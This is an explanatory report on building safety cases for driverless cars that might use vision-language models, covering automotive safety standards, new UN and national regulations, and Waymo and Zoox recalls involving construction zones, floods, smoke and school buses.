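Each part of a system has to be more reliable than the whole system needs to be. If detection, interpretation and planning each succeed 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three succeed in 0.99³, or about 97%, of cases. To reach 99.9% overall, each has to succeed about 99.97% of the time. Showing that for one part takes about 9,000 independent scenes without an error, while showing 99.9% for the whole system takes about 3,000. Testing the whole system therefore takes fewer scenes to support the main claim, but the parts still have to be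 tested separately to find out what to fix.

The incidents behind Waymo's freeway recall would have weakened this safety case in two places. In its NHTSA filing, Waymo says six cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026 and drove past them into construction zones, which is a failure of detection or interpretation. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. In May, seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. If those cars recognised the construction zone but gave priority to other hazards, one of the two causes Waymo lists, the failure was in planning.

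The hardest part of the case to support is probably detecting missed signs, because the car can't flag a sign it didn't detect. A developer who searches the logs for signs will mostly find the ones the car handled. The Phoenix zones were planned in advance, so comparing a list of closures with the cars' routes could have exposed the problem without relying on the cars' perception. Waymo's remedy includes changes to better identify planned zones, but these don't help with a flagger who stepped into the road five minutes ago, which is when developers most want a language model's knowledge.

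### What the safety standards ask

Four documents cover most of the work behind a safety case. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken steering sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could control it. These ratings determine how strictly they have to develop and test the parts involved, with level D the strictest. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to step in, so engineers usually have to assume the worst rating for controllability.

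ISO 26262 offers little help when every part works as designed but the car still fails to interpret a flagger's signals. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which it calls a functional insufficiency. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger one, such as low sun behind a paddle, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions they haven't found. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* quotes a letter in which the head of NHTSA, the US regulator, also applied the term to cars that cannot detect and respond to emergency scenes.

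ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds requirements for AI components in road vehicles. Developers have to specify what the training and test data must contain, look for gaps in the data, and keep evidence that the trained component meets its safety requirements. UL 4600 is a standard for the safety case itself. It lists hazards and topics that the safety case must address, requires an independent assessment, and calls for measurements after release that would reveal a false assumption. For temporary signs, one such measurement could be the number of closed ramps a vehicle enters for every 1,000 it passes, though UL 4600 does not set a pass mark.

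The data requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 are the hardest to meet with a backbone trained on undocumented web text. The developer can't show that the text covered flaggers adequately or that it didn't include thousands of confident but wrong explanations of who may direct traffic, and can't be sure that the test questions weren't in the training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary of broad sources doesn't settle any of these points. ISO 26262 also calls for engineers to trace each requirement to the part of the software that fulfils it, and a VLM has no identifiable part that fulfils "obey a flagger".

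One can reasonably argue that the finished car's behaviour matters more than the origin of its knowledge, since nobody has a complete record of what a human driver has read either. Developers could treat the backbone as a part of unknown quality and surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. This works well for preventing collisions but badly for following temporary signs, because a rule about distance doesn't cover what a sign means. For signs, developers need direct evidence of the backbone's knowledge, and without records of its training data, they have to get that evidence from a large number of new test scenes.

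Robot standards have a similar gap. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, and ISO 13482, for personal-care robots, mainly cover physical hazards from the machine, such as its speed, force and distance from people. An arm could stay within all those limits and still pour bleach into an acid cleaner. Tests such as ASIMOV-2.0 cover knowledge of such hazards, but only as research benchmarks.

### UN, American, European and Chinese rules

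The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, as in Europe. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

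Neither text has replaced national law yet. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the approval regulation, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to be in force about a month after the vote. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country must also finish its own rulemaking before it can enforce them.

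The safety case is central to both texts. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation, lists a safety management system with audits, credible simulation, track and road tests, monitoring after release, and a recorder for safety data. The draft describes duties, such as detecting and responding to relevant objects and events, without setting numerical thresholds. It also requires no particular technology, so a developer with a language model in the car has to make the same kind of case as one without. UN News adds that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human.

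A rule without thresholds can cover a flagger, a flood and situations nobody has foreseen, but two authorities could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence about temporary signs. A guidance document is supposed to reduce such differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party was still reviewing it in September 2026.

American law differs because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first American performance standards for automated vehicles. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to finish the standards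 before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. The consortium started on 30 July 2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, so its three years end in July 2029, after NHTSA's target date.

For now, federal oversight relies mostly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. On 26 June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed safety and transparency programme (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

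An objective standard would be easier to enforce than a safety case, but developers could train for its fixed tests. For example, a car that stops for one standard stop paddle at one distance may not have learned what a flagger is. An opinion piece in Streetsblog proposes that the American standards test exceptional situations, including what a car does when its confidence drops and what a remote helper may authorise. These tests would cover the right abilities, but the regulator would have to vary the scenes and keep some secret.

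The European Union's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, already require a safety management system and an assessment of the manufacturer's safety evidence. China described its national regulation to the UN working party in January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation is based on the draft global text but has additional and more detailed provisions. A company selling in both places could reuse much of its safety case but would probably need extra tests for China.

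### Floods, smoke, school buses and emergency scenes

Waymo's low crash rate is consistent with its recalls, because a car can break an important rule many times without hitting anything. The filings and investigations below don't attribute any failure to a language model or establish whether one was involved, but they can help to show where knowledge from text might have made a difference.

Waymo's flood recall followed an event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed, according to its NHTSA filing. Public safety advice often warns against driving into floodwater of unknown depth, so a language model would very likely advise stopping. But the car had already detected the danger, so the advice would have helped only if the planner had to obey it. Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep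 cars away from faster roads likely to flood, which didn't require the cars to understand floods better.

The best example of where world knowledge could help is a recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty Zoox car that came upon heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was injured, and Zoox updated the software on all 105 vehicles. A detector trained on cones and fire engines would have had little to detect. Most people would infer that the smoke might hide a fire and firefighters, and a VLM plausibly could too. A test of this ability would also have to include harmless steam from a manhole, because a car that stops for every cloud would block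 the street.

Zoox found no similar event in its own records, but in July NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. It had documented cars driving into active scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters. According to The Next Web, the agency also listed failures to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones in its letter, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". World knowledge could help a car interpret an unusual combination of these cues, but better perception and more training examples seem a more direct remedy for failing to recognise a flashing light on its own.

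School buses are a weaker argument for adding a language model. In the 2025 fault, the cars stopped correctly but then drove on because the software gave priority to not blocking the bus. A formal check that put the duty to stay stopped first would have been a simpler solution than a VLM.

The problem continued after the fix, for a different reason. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the assistant answered "No" and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus in all. The assistant surely knew the law, so the error was probably in reading the scene. A VLM could have checked the camera images too, and the car could have stayed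 stopped if the VLM and the assistant disagreed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports at least 19 earlier illegal passes in Texas during that school year.

NHTSA also opened an inquiry in January after a Waymo car struck a child near a school (NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)). NTSB investigators, apparently examining the same collision, found that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, and that the child reported minor injuries. Knowing that children run into the road at school times could justify a slower approach. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 4.8 metres to stop from 17 mph, and 1.7 metres from 10 mph. But a developer can also program a lower speed near schools as a fixed rule, without using a language model.

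Waymo and Zoox could test these possibilities by replaying the stored sensor data from each event with and without a VLM's advice, and checking whether the planned path changed before the car entered the water, the smoke or the closed lane. Replaying ordinary drives the same way would show how often the advice stopped a car for no reason.
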